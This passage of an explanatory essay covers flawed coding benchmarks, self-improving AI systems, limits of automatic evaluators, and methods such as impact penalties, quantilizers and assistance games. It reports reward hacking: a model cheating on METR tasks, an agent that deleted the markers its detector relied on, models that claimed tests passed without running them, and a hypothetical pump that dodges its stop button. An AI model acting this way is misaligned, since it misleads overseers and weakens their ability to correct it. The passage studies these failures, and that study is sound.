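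The lowest figure is the most relevant to someone who wants work done within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it couldn't cheat. Using the highest figure means crediting the model with software it may never have written. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate partly reflects how clearly people stated the rules.

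METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Tests that reject correct programs

A test can also be stricter than the task description. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems, and a model is given each description but not the tests its program must pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

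In about 49 of the problems, the tests required details that a correct program did not need. One required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct program that used another name failed. In about 26, the description was underspecified because it left out functionality that the tests checked. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests checked repairs to three faults. The other seven had miscellaneous flaws.

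Since OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, the proportion of flawed problems in the whole set is probably lower. The 82 known flawed problems make up 16% of the 500.

If a problem's description doesn't determine the answer, a model that gets it right may have seen the answer before, so passing can be a worse sign than failing. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had already learned of the parameter from the software's later release notes.

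OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, to developers but withdrew this advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests were too strict, and some task descriptions were misleading or omitted requirements. In one case reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two.

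Other tests were too lenient. The engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about an earlier audit of 100 random tasks, describes a task where users should be able to register without an email address. The tests supplied an address every time, so a program that still required one would pass.

The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 200 of its tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, it must have passed at least 105. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, also found that some models had copied solutions from a project's history. Some flaws raise scores and others lower them, so the total has no simple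 correction.

### Moving the goalposts

Withdrawing a benchmark after models start doing well on it can look like a refusal to admit success. When a machine passes a test of intelligence and critics of AI say the test did not measure what they meant, their opponents often accuse them of changing the standard.

Neth thinks that moving the goalposts for machine intelligence is often reasonable. He sees benchmarks as proxies for intelligence, so when a machine without general intelligence passes one, we learn what the proxy leaves out. He treats the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, as such a proxy and not as a definition of intelligence.

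The history of computer chess supports his view. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) says researchers once expected serious progress at chess to bring many general insights and techniques for practical problems. It did not, so chess was a poor guide to the wider ability they had in mind.

The opposing complaint is that if people replace every test once a machine passes it, no result could disprove the claim that machines lack intelligence. This complaint has some basis. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* also lists arithmetic, memory and theorem proving among the signs of intelligence that fell out of use once machines outperformed people. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) remarks that people treat success on fixed tasks as progress towards intelligence but never quite as reaching it. Yudkowsky suggests this is partly because people give a machine no credit for solutions that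 seem obvious to them, however hard those solutions would be to find by chance.

Neth's argument doesn't explain how to tell a correction from an excuse when people choose the goal after seeing the results. If a strong system passes each of 20 independent tests 90% of the time, there is an 88% chance that it fails at least one, so a critic who chooses the test afterwards will usually find a failure. A weak system that passes each test 10% of the time has the same 88% chance of passing at least one, so its supporters will usually find a success to advertise.

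A revision is more convincing if the critic can name what the old test missed and say in advance what result on a new test would count. OpenAI's audits meet the first condition because they identify specific kinds of flaw and give examples that others can check. The second condition is harder to meet for "intelligence". *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that progress requires a precise, quantitative definition, and that dictionary definitions don't help because they aren't measurable.

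Some critics would reject any benchmark. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that a benchmark can show whether a system gives correct answers but not whether it used general intelligence to produce them. If so, the complaint about untestability holds for benchmarks. Evidence about how a system reached its answers could still count, as it did when GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the release notes.

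## Can a system be shown to improve itself without a precise goal?

Judging whether a new version of a system is better than the old one takes much less information than describing the ideal version. The traveller could not list all 12 features she cares about, but if two versions of the booking program each chose a room for her, she could probably say which room she preferred. An evaluator (the test, judge or reward model that decides whether to accept a new version) also only needs to rank the new version against the old.

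A vague goal often fails to supply even that. Suppose the program's developers want it to find rooms that are cheap, quiet, clean, central and easy to cancel, but they have not decided how much each of these matters. The new version is clearly better only if it wins on all five. If the criteria are independent and each version is equally likely to win on any of them, the new version wins all five with probability 1/32, and so does the old one. With $m$ criteria, the probability that one version beats the other on everything is

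$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m = 2^{1-m}.$$

If each criterion on a list is equally likely to favor either of two versions of a system, independently of the others, the chance that one version is better on every criterion is one in 16 for five criteria and one in 2,048 for twelve. With five criteria, the list doesn't determine which version is better for the other 15 pairs in every 16. Positive correlation between the criteria would make clear results more common.

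Assigning weights to the criteria would settle every case, but the result can depend on which weights are chosen. If the old version scores 8 for price and 4 for quiet, and the new one scores 6 and 7, the new version wins by 13 to 12 when both criteria count equally. If price counts double, the old version wins by 20 to 19.

If we accept every version that beats the previous one on most criteria, the system can still end up worse on all of them. Suppose a program scores 5 on each of three criteria, and each update raises two scores by one point and lowers the third by three. The scores could go from (5, 5, 5) to (6, 6, 2), then to (7, 3, 3), and then to (4, 4, 4).

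The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raised a similar difficulty in 2015, pointing out that a change to a general system may improve it in one domain and make it worse in another. Comparing the system's optimization power before and after the change would not avoid this difficulty, because measuring optimization power also requires a ranking of outcomes.

### The Gödel machine

One way to avoid the problem is to fix the ranking of outcomes before the system starts to change itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, has a utility function that assigns a value to outcomes. While the machine works on its task, another part of it searches for proofs. The machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. The rewrite can change any part of the code, including the proof search.

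Earlier attempts at self-improvement relied on people to judge the results. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO modified its own problem-solving rules. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey Schmidhuber co-wrote, EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

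The Gödel machine needs no such user, but its proofs concern only the utility function it starts with. If that function left out a feature people cared about, the machine could correctly prove that a rewrite raised its utility even though the rewrite sacrificed that feature.

Proofs of this kind are also out of reach for practical systems. A tool for running tests may help a coding agent in one setup but confuse it in another, and nobody knows how to prove in advance which will happen.

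### Benchmark scores instead of proofs

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests. The system starts with a simple coding agent. Each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the records of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The agents' language model never changes, so any improvement comes from the software around it.

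After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On 50 problems from Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On all of Polyglot, the starting agent scored 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%. The drop from 38.0% to 30.7% looks like the regressional effect, since an agent chosen for its score on 50 problems was probably a little lucky on them.

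The rest of the gain carried over to another benchmark and a newer language model, so luck does not explain it. The agent that developed on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. With the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same agent solved 59.5% of a set of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent.

These results show that the agents became better at coding. This is self-improvement in a stronger sense only if they also became better at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues assume that the two go together, because an agent improves itself by editing code. A comparison run supports this assumption. In it, the starting agent made all the changes, and scores rose at first but soon levelled off. Yampolskiy's difficulty also appeared on a small scale. A run that used only Python problems produced an agent that was slightly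 better at Python, but worse at other languages, than the agent from a run that used problems in all the languages.

In a separate experiment, an agent raised its score without making the intended improvement. The language model sometimes made up tool use in its text, for example writing that tests had passed when it had never run them. To detect this, the researchers added markers to the record whenever an agent used a tool. A marker in the model's own text meant that it had imitated a tool's output. Agents could earn up to 2 points for avoiding this fault and using real tools. One agent reduced the fault and scored 1.67. Another scored 2.0 after removing the markers that the detector relied on.

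The score therefore ranked these two agents in the wrong order. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such hacking was more frequent when they left the code visible.

### Why no automatic evaluator is perfect

A better detector would have caught that agent. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic evaluator could catch every such case without also rejecting real improvements. They call an evaluator sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. They prove that an evaluator that always reaches a verdict cannot be both sound and complete.

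The proof uses a very simple goal. A program's true score $J$ is 1 if the program stops and outputs 1 when its input is 0. Otherwise $J$ is 0. Given an old program $p$ and a new program $q$, the evaluator $V(p,q)$ returns 1 to accept $q$ and 0 to reject it.

Take an old program that outputs 0, so that $J(p) = 0$. Now write a new program that runs the evaluator on the pair $(p,q)$ and outputs the opposite of the verdict:

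$$q(0) = 1 - V(p,q).$$

The new program refers to itself, which is legitimate because of a result called Kleene's recursion theorem. It lets a programmer write a program as if the program had access to its own code. The evaluator always reaches a verdict, so the new program always stops. There are two possibilities:

- If the evaluator accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is no better than $p$. The evaluator has accepted a program that is not an improvement.
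- If the evaluator rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is better than $p$. The evaluator has rejected an improvement.

For a single evaluator of this kind, Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem from 1953. The theorem covers properties of what programs do, rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can always tell which programs have it. For any given old program, "scores higher than the old program" is a property of this kind.

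The proof goes further than Rice's theorem by constructing the program on which a given evaluator fails. It also extends to an evaluator with the easier task of finding one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. Suppose the list consists of copies of the old program and one new program, which runs the evaluator and outputs 0 if the evaluator picks it and 1 if it doesn't. The evaluator is wrong either way, because the new program is an improvement only if the evaluator doesn't pick it.

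Letting the evaluator make random choices doesn't help either. If an evaluator tosses coins but always stops and is wrong at most a third of the time, a computer could work through every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the exact probability of acceptance and give the more likely verdict. This would be a perfect evaluator that needs no coins, which the first proof rules out. Hiding the evaluator makes the troublesome program harder to find, but that program still exists. A system might also learn to predict a hidden evaluator from its past verdicts.

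The proof describes the worst case, using a contrived program, so it does not show that real evaluators are usually wrong or that systems cannot improve. Either guarantee is easy to achieve alone, because an evaluator can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

The Gödel machine is sound if its proof system is. Moser and colleagues show that, for their simple goal, the machine must miss infinitely many improvements. Some old programs score 0 because they run forever. To prove that a new program is better than one of these, the machine must prove that the old one will never stop and output 1, and no proof system can do this in every case. If the machine missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to a list of exceptions would produce a complete system, which is impossible.

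### What bounded testing recovers and what it misses

In practice, evaluators stop a test after a set time. Moser and colleagues show that this restores both guarantees, but only for the score the test measures. Suppose an evaluator considers a fixed number of proposals, waits a fixed time for each to appear, and runs each for at most $T$ steps. It can then test every proposal and return one that beats the old program, if one exists.

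The self-referring program no longer causes trouble. To reverse the verdict, it would have to run the whole evaluator, which takes more than $T$ steps, so it would run out of time and score 0.

A series of updates can make a system worse even if each one improves the tested score. Suppose a program has six tasks. The test counts only correct answers that arrive within the time limit, while the true score also counts late ones.

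| Version | Correct and fast | Correct but slow | Wrong | Tested score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one correct answer and makes another correct answer wrong. The evaluator accepts all three updates, and the true score falls from 6 to 3. In reward-model overoptimization, true performance usually improves for a while before it declines, but here it falls from the first update.

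Nothing in this example tries to deceive the evaluator, and a test with a longer time limit would immediately reveal the loss. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. They prove by construction that such a decline can happen, but do not estimate how often it does.

### Uncomputable goals and vague ones

The impossibility proof uses a precise goal, that a program should output 1 when its input is 0. No procedure can determine for every program whether it meets that goal, so writing the goal in more detail would not help.

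An evaluator can score the booking program on all five criteria and still not know whether it has improved, because the developers have not decided what counts as better. More computing time would not settle the question, but the developers could settle it by choosing weights for the criteria, even rough ones.

The six-task example involves neither difficulty. It is clear which answers are correct, and a longer test would count them. The evaluator goes wrong because its score omits correct answers that arrive late, so its objective is underspecified.

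The impossibility proof applies only if the goal can rank at least two programs. If a goal is so vague that no version ever counts as better than another, an evaluator that rejects everything makes no mistakes, though it is useless. The proof can still apply to the five unweighted criteria, because a version that is better on all five does count as better overall.

The theorems also don't cover an evaluator that asks a person, because the proof requires the evaluator to be a computer program. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on judgements from outside the system. This leaves open whether people would judge well. Two developers who weight price and quiet differently could disagree about a new version however long they tested it.

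For current systems, missing and unweighted criteria seem a more pressing problem than uncomputability. The tests used by the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems already have time limits, which block the self-referring program, but a time limit doesn't ensure that a test measures what people want.

### Evaluators that change

A fixed test also stops being informative once most new versions do well on it. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluators improve alongside the agents they judge. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

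The danger is that scores could rise because an evaluator has become more lenient. The system therefore divides its search into periods:

1. During each period, one evaluator stays fixed and judges all the agents of a given kind, such as those that write papers.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on fixed reference data, such as papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
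3. At a checkpoint, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it has a better score on the reference data.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It judges agents again only when the search returns to them.

The score in the third step is a deliberately low estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, which allows for the number of cases it has judged. If the estimate has a 5% chance of being too high, an evaluator that was right in 9 cases out of 10 would score 64%, and one that was right in 85 out of 100 would score 78%. The second would win despite its lower raw accuracy.

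If each measured accuracy is within $\eta$ of the true value, and the system selects the evaluator with the highest measured accuracy, a replacement can be at most $2\eta$ less accurate than its predecessor on the reference data. The checkpoints get further apart as the search continues, so the work of judging agents again stays in proportion to the total work.

Erasing the old scores turned out to matter. When the researchers kept them, a new evaluator barely altered the ranking of agents.

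| Task | Evaluators stay fixed | Evaluators change |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, DeepSWE | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Coding, Polyglot | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Papers accepted by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Average grade for proofs, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The coding results are the strongest evidence of improvement, because they come from running the programs on problems that were not used in the search. An evolving code reviewer supplied an extra score during the search but was not used to score these results. However, each main comparison uses only one search per method, so chance may explain some of the differences, especially the small one on Polyglot.

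The figures for papers and proofs in the right-hand column also come from longer searches. With about as much searching as the fixed-evaluator method, the system's papers still showed a large gain, with an acceptance rate of 38.8%. Its proofs did no better than that method's at 3.73, even with somewhat more searching.

The results for papers show how reviewers can agree on a ranking without agreeing on a standard. One of the four reviewers accepted 5% of the best writer's papers, and another accepted 86%. Yet all four accepted more papers from this writer than from the one that developed under fixed evaluators, although for the strictest reviewer the difference was only 5% against 1%. The new system produced one of the four reviewers, but the other three still accepted an average of about 44% of the best writer's papers, compared with about 26% of the other writer's.

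All four reviewers were AI systems, which can favour AI writing. One reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues rewarded an outgoing reviewer's successors for rejecting AI-written papers that it had accepted.

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers in the reference data and 29% to 31% of the AI-written ones. It agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time. People had accepted half of the human papers, so nearly all of the reviewer's errors must have been rejections of papers they had accepted. Treating equal acceptance rates as fair assumes that the AI papers were about as good as the human ones, which nobody checked.

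Which system is better at writing proofs may depend on whether nearly complete proofs are good enough. The new system averaged 4.33 and a system designed by people averaged 4.07, but each average has a standard error of about 0.4. The new system earned at least 6 marks out of 7 on 61.7% of its proofs, compared with 55.0% for the hand-designed one. However, it earned full marks on only 48.3%, compared with 55.0% for the hand-designed system. When the researchers left out the grader that their own system had developed, the averages were almost equal.

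In a blog post about the work, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe these as early results from short searches. They also recognise that the reference data stop the evaluators from drifting but limit them to what those data can measure. If the people who accepted or rejected the papers ignored some quality, matching their decisions more closely would not teach an evaluator to notice it. Extra objectives, such as the penalty for accepting AI papers, can go beyond the reference data, but somebody has to choose them.

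### Improving with few reference answers or none

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, note that self-improving systems are usually built on the assumption that a reliable measure already exists. Their measure develops by combining small programs that each detect one kind of flaw. Many tasks have little reference data, and the measure learns to agree with only ten reference items. The researchers check it against separate items not used to develop it.

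An evaluator can also start from the instruction alone. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads an instruction about organising computer files, invents examples of right and wrong results, and writes a program to tell them apart. The program stays fixed while an agent improves its method, but the system may revise the program between rounds. An agent using the model GLM-5.2 went from completing 6 of 30 tasks to completing 18, according to tests written by people.

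The invented examples made the evaluators look more reliable than they were. Their verdicts matched the human-written tests on all 141 of those examples, but on only 113 of 122 results that agents later produced. The evaluators accepted 21 distinct GLM-5.2 results, three of which were wrong. Revisions removed these errors, but Li and colleagues needed the human-written tests to find them.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, removed outside answers from the process. Their evaluator inspects the results of an agent's work, for example by reading the cells of a spreadsheet to check that the totals agree. Both the agent and the evaluator revise their procedures during a task, but the original request stays fixed, so they have something to check against.

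The Red Queen system had a pass rate of 37.0% on 600 office tasks, compared with 22.3% for a single attempt by the same language model. Without its reference data, it reached 33.7%. A different search method that could see the benchmark's scores reached 42.6%. Without those scores, the full Red Queen system achieved about 70% of that method's gain over a single attempt.

Changing the evaluator accounted for little of this. With a fixed evaluator, the pass rate was 35.4%, a difference of 1.6 points, which is about as large as the variation between runs. Actively inspecting the work seems to have contributed more, since the rate fell to 34.3% without it.

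These experiments suggest that a system can improve without an outside measure of success, but showing that it has improved is harder. Lin and colleagues could report a gain only because the benchmark had official checks, which they withheld from the system and applied at the end.

### Two measures of Claude's part in AI research

Claims about how much AI systems now contribute to their own development also depend on the measure chosen. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, but found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

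These findings are compatible. If the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of the total time and now took none, while everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the original time and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require AI to save half of the total time. Claude's work actually takes some time and people supervise it, but Claude may also speed up work that it doesn't lead.

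The share of work that Claude leads measures who does the work, and it could rise even if the results stayed the same. It also depends on what counts as leading, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Acceleration is closer to what people usually mean by AI improving AI. But measuring it requires an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, and finding that the pace has not doubled does not rule out a smaller acceleration.

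## How can the gaps in an objective be filled or made harmless?

The traveller has options besides listing all 12 features or accepting whatever the program books. She could list a few more features, or tell the program not to change anything she didn't mention. She could have it search less hard for a low price, or answer its questions before it books. She could also rely on what it has learned about travellers' usual preferences. Researchers have studied a version of each approach.

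### Writing more down

If the traveller could name the nine features she left out, she could complete her request with nine more clauses. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* opens with a wish for immortality from the Open-Source Wish Project, an attempt to word wishes without loopholes. The wish includes protection from any illness that causes pain for "more than ten days consecutively or fifteen days in any year", which would still allow nine days of agony every year.

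Yudkowsky thinks such lists fail because they record verdicts instead of the reasons behind them. A person rejects a plan to blow up a building with their mother inside because they foresee that she would die, not because they have a rule against it. Patching a wish means judging one path at a time, and there are too many to judge them all. He compares this to programming a chess machine by choosing a move for every possible position.

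Stating the reasons behind a goal is shorter than listing every outcome to avoid. "She must be alive and unhurt" rules out the explosion, the fall and many disasters nobody has thought of. But reasons have to be weighed against each other. Yudkowsky asks whether it would be right to save her if that meant a murderer's death, or the loss of every copy of a fugue by Bach. The instructions for a device that can bring about almost anything might have to cover all such choices. A booking program can do far less, so its list of reasons only has to cover how rooms and bookings can differ.

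The owner of the robot with two doors knew exactly what she wanted but could not express it as a reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves the general theorem behind this case. It also shows that Markov reward functions, which have no memory, cannot capture some rankings of policies or of sequences of events.

Suppose a cleaning robot on a grid of squares may go in any direction as long as it never turns. A Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, cannot express this rule. If always going north and always going east are both optimal from every square, a robot that zigzags between them does just as well. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that this is because any mixture of optimal policies is also optimal. Similarly, no Markovian reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability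 the only best policy, since always playing rock would earn as much.

A slightly different goal can avoid the difficulty. If the owner of the two doors wants at least one locked, she can give a point for each locked door. Locking both earns two points, locking only one earns one, and locking neither earns nothing, so every acceptable policy scores higher than the unacceptable one. She could not give the three acceptable policies equal scores, because the unacceptable one would then get the same score.

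Some of the other counterexamples matter less in practice. A reward function cannot favour one policy over another if they differ only in a situation the system never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats policies that lead to the same outcomes as interchangeable, so this limitation does not matter to anyone who cares only about outcomes.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that constructs a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found some sets that no reward function could express, and these were more common when the policies differed a lot from one another. They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.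 A designer therefore needs to know where the system will operate.

Giving the robot memory solves the problem of the doors. If the robot's situation includes what it did at the first door, the owner can reward it for doing the same at the second. This becomes difficult when anything in the past might matter, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Memory also doesn't help if the owner forgot to mention the doors.

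### Leaving the rest alone

A robot could protect a vase that nobody mentioned if it left everything outside its task as it found it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's resource model, this would work if the robot kept all omitted features at their starting values and the proxy gave the remaining features the same value as true utility does with the omitted features fixed at those starting values. Any gain in the proxy would then be an equal gain in true utility.

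In Neth's two-feature world, an optimizer that starts at $(3,3)$ and is not allowed to change $y$ raises $x$ to 3.58, which raises true utility from 6 to 6.58. Optimizing $x$ without this restriction lowers true utility to 4.25. However, the restriction also blocks useful trades. At $(4,2)$, no resources are unused, so the optimizer can do nothing, even though moving some resources from $x$ to $y$ would raise true utility from 6 to 6.64.

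Because the robot has to hold constant features that nobody listed, researchers have tried penalizing changes in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2017 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to heavily penalize an AI system for making the world diverge from how it would have been if the system had never existed.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed soon afterwards, penalizes changes in what the system could achieve. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which the system does not have to pursue. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be how well it could achieve auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. In simplified form, the system then maximizes

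$$R(s,a) - \lambda \sum_i \bigl|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|,$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot can save 2 points by carrying a parcel along a short route that breaks a vase. One auxiliary goal is to fill the vase with water, and the robot's ability to do this has a value of 10 while the vase is intact and 0 once it breaks. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the penalty for the short route is 5 points, more than the 2 points it saves, so the robot takes the longer route. The penalty also applies to increases in ability, which would discourage the robot from picking up a master key it did not need. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that even with randomly generated auxiliary goals, agents behaved cautiously and still completed the task.

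Random goals protect the vase only if breaking it affects the robot's ability to achieve at least one of them. If the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, is too low, the robot breaks the vase anyway, and if it is too high, the robot does nothing useful. The penalty can also discourage tasks that are worthwhile because of how much they change, such as curing a disease.

Any penalty on change also needs a baseline to compare the world with, and the obvious choices each go wrong:

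- The world at the start. The robot has a reason to stop other people from changing anything, for example by keeping them from eating their lunch.
- The world as it would be if the robot had never acted. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues described a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Once it has the reward, it can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.
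- The world as it would be if the robot did nothing from now on. The robot has no reason to put the vase back. But if it has left a tap running, turning the tap off counts as a change, because the room would otherwise flood.

A designer could choose a different baseline for each case, but would need to know which changes people want the robot to prevent, undo or leave alone. Choosing the baselines therefore requires much of the information that the objective left out.

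### Optimizing less hard

A program that always books the cheapest room will find a fraudulent listing if one exists. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which limits how far a system can depart from behaviour people already trust. It starts with a trusted distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as the rooms that ordinary travellers book. It ranks the actions by the objective, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

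No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $c(a)$ is any cost that is never negative, and $p(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability of choosing action $a$, then

$$\sum_a p(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

With $q = 0.01$, the expected cost is at most 100 times what it would be under the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know the cost, so it also covers features left out of the objective.

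Suppose one in 10,000 of the rooms that ordinary travellers book is fraudulent and, in the worst case for the bound, every fraudulent room is cheaper than every genuine one.

| Fraction kept, $q$ | Optimization in bits | Chance of booking a fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 | certain |

Best-of-$n$ sampling, one of the two methods in Gao and colleagues' experiments, has a similar limit. It can select an answer only if that answer is among the $n$ drawn, so it makes any answer at most $n$ times as likely as a single draw would.

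How useful the bound is depends on the trusted distribution. If ordinary travellers already lose an average of £5 each to fraud, a bound of 100 times that allows an average loss of £500. The bound also weakens if the system makes many choices separately. Over ten steps with $q = 0.01$ at each, a harmful sequence could become $100^{10}$ times as likely. Choosing once among whole plans brings the limit back to 100. A quantilizer also rarely finds solutions that people would almost never try, and those may be the reason someone wanted a powerful optimizer.

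The other way to optimize less is to stop in time. In a procedure Neth calls "chill optimization", people construct the best proxy they can, let a system optimize it, and stop when things start to get worse. Then they look for a better proxy and repeat. They only need to tell whether true utility is rising or falling, not measure it.

In Neth's two-feature world, an optimizer that maximizes $x$ from $(3,3)$ produces an early gain, and stopping it when the decline starts would keep that gain. From $(4,2)$, the decline starts immediately, so the person should stop the optimizer at once and change the proxy.

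Neth finds this approach plausible but doubts that people can always notice the decline, because some features are hard to observe and damage may appear only after a delay. People also have to work out what caused the decline. If a natural disaster or someone hostile is making things worse overall while the proxy is helping, stopping the optimizer would be a mistake. An institution may also have legal reasons to keep using a failing measure.

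Stopping also requires a system that lets people stop it. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an outcome pump with an "Emergency Regret Button". The pump treats any future in which the user presses the button as extremely undesirable. In the story, a burning beam falls on the user before he can reach the button, so the pump avoids that future without pleasing him. An absence of complaints is another proxy that a powerful optimizer can satisfy in unwelcome ways. Neth thinks it is still probably easier to build AI systems that accept being switched off than to construct the best proxy for every state of the world.

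### Treating the request as evidence

An AI system can treat a request as a possibly incomplete account of what someone wants. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which a system treats the reward function it receives as evidence about the true one. The system assumes that the designer chose a reward that would produce good behaviour in the situations she had in mind, and that this reward may be wrong in others.

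Suppose the traveller wrote her request for a town where every room has a lock. A traveller who cares about locks and one who doesn't would both have been happy to leave them out, so the omission shows nothing about what she wants. If the program thought it equally likely that she did or did not care, it should still think so. But suppose half the rooms in the town had no lock, and a traveller who cared would have mentioned locks 80% of the time. Her silence would then lower the probability that she cares from 1/2 to

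$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

When she moves on from the first town to one where some rooms don't lock, the program should recognise that her request does not cover locks. It can then pick a room that locks in case she cares, or ask her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated robot whose designer had written a reward for maps without lava. When lava appeared on new maps, a robot that was uncertain about the intended reward and planned cautiously was much better at avoiding it than one that took the written reward literally. The same caution would also keep the robot away from a harmless new surface. And it works only if the robot can distinguish lava from the terrain it already knows, because a feature it cannot detect will not make it uncertain.

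### When is a question worth asking?

An assistance game is a model in which a person and a machine both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a version of it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The machine has a reason to ask questions because the answers help it do what the person wants.

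Suppose the program must choose between a quiet, expensive room and a noisy, cheap one, and assigns a 50% probability to the traveller needing quiet.

| | Quiet room | Noisy room |
|---|---|---|
| She needs quiet | 10 | 0 |
| She does not | 6 | 8 |
| Average | 8 | 4 |

If the program doesn't ask, its best choice is to book the quiet room, which scores 8 on average. If it asks first, it scores 10 half of the time and 8 the other half, for an average of 9. Asking is worthwhile if the question annoys her by less than one point.

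The same reasoning can make a machine accept correction. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to a booking being worth 10 or $-10$. Booking without asking is worth 0 on average, but letting her cancel is worth 5, because she will cancel only if the booking is bad. If the program is certain that the booking is worth 10, letting her cancel gains nothing. If it also expects her to cancel by mistake one time in ten, letting her decide lowers the average value from 10 to 9. An assistance game therefore gives little protection against a system that is confident and wrong.

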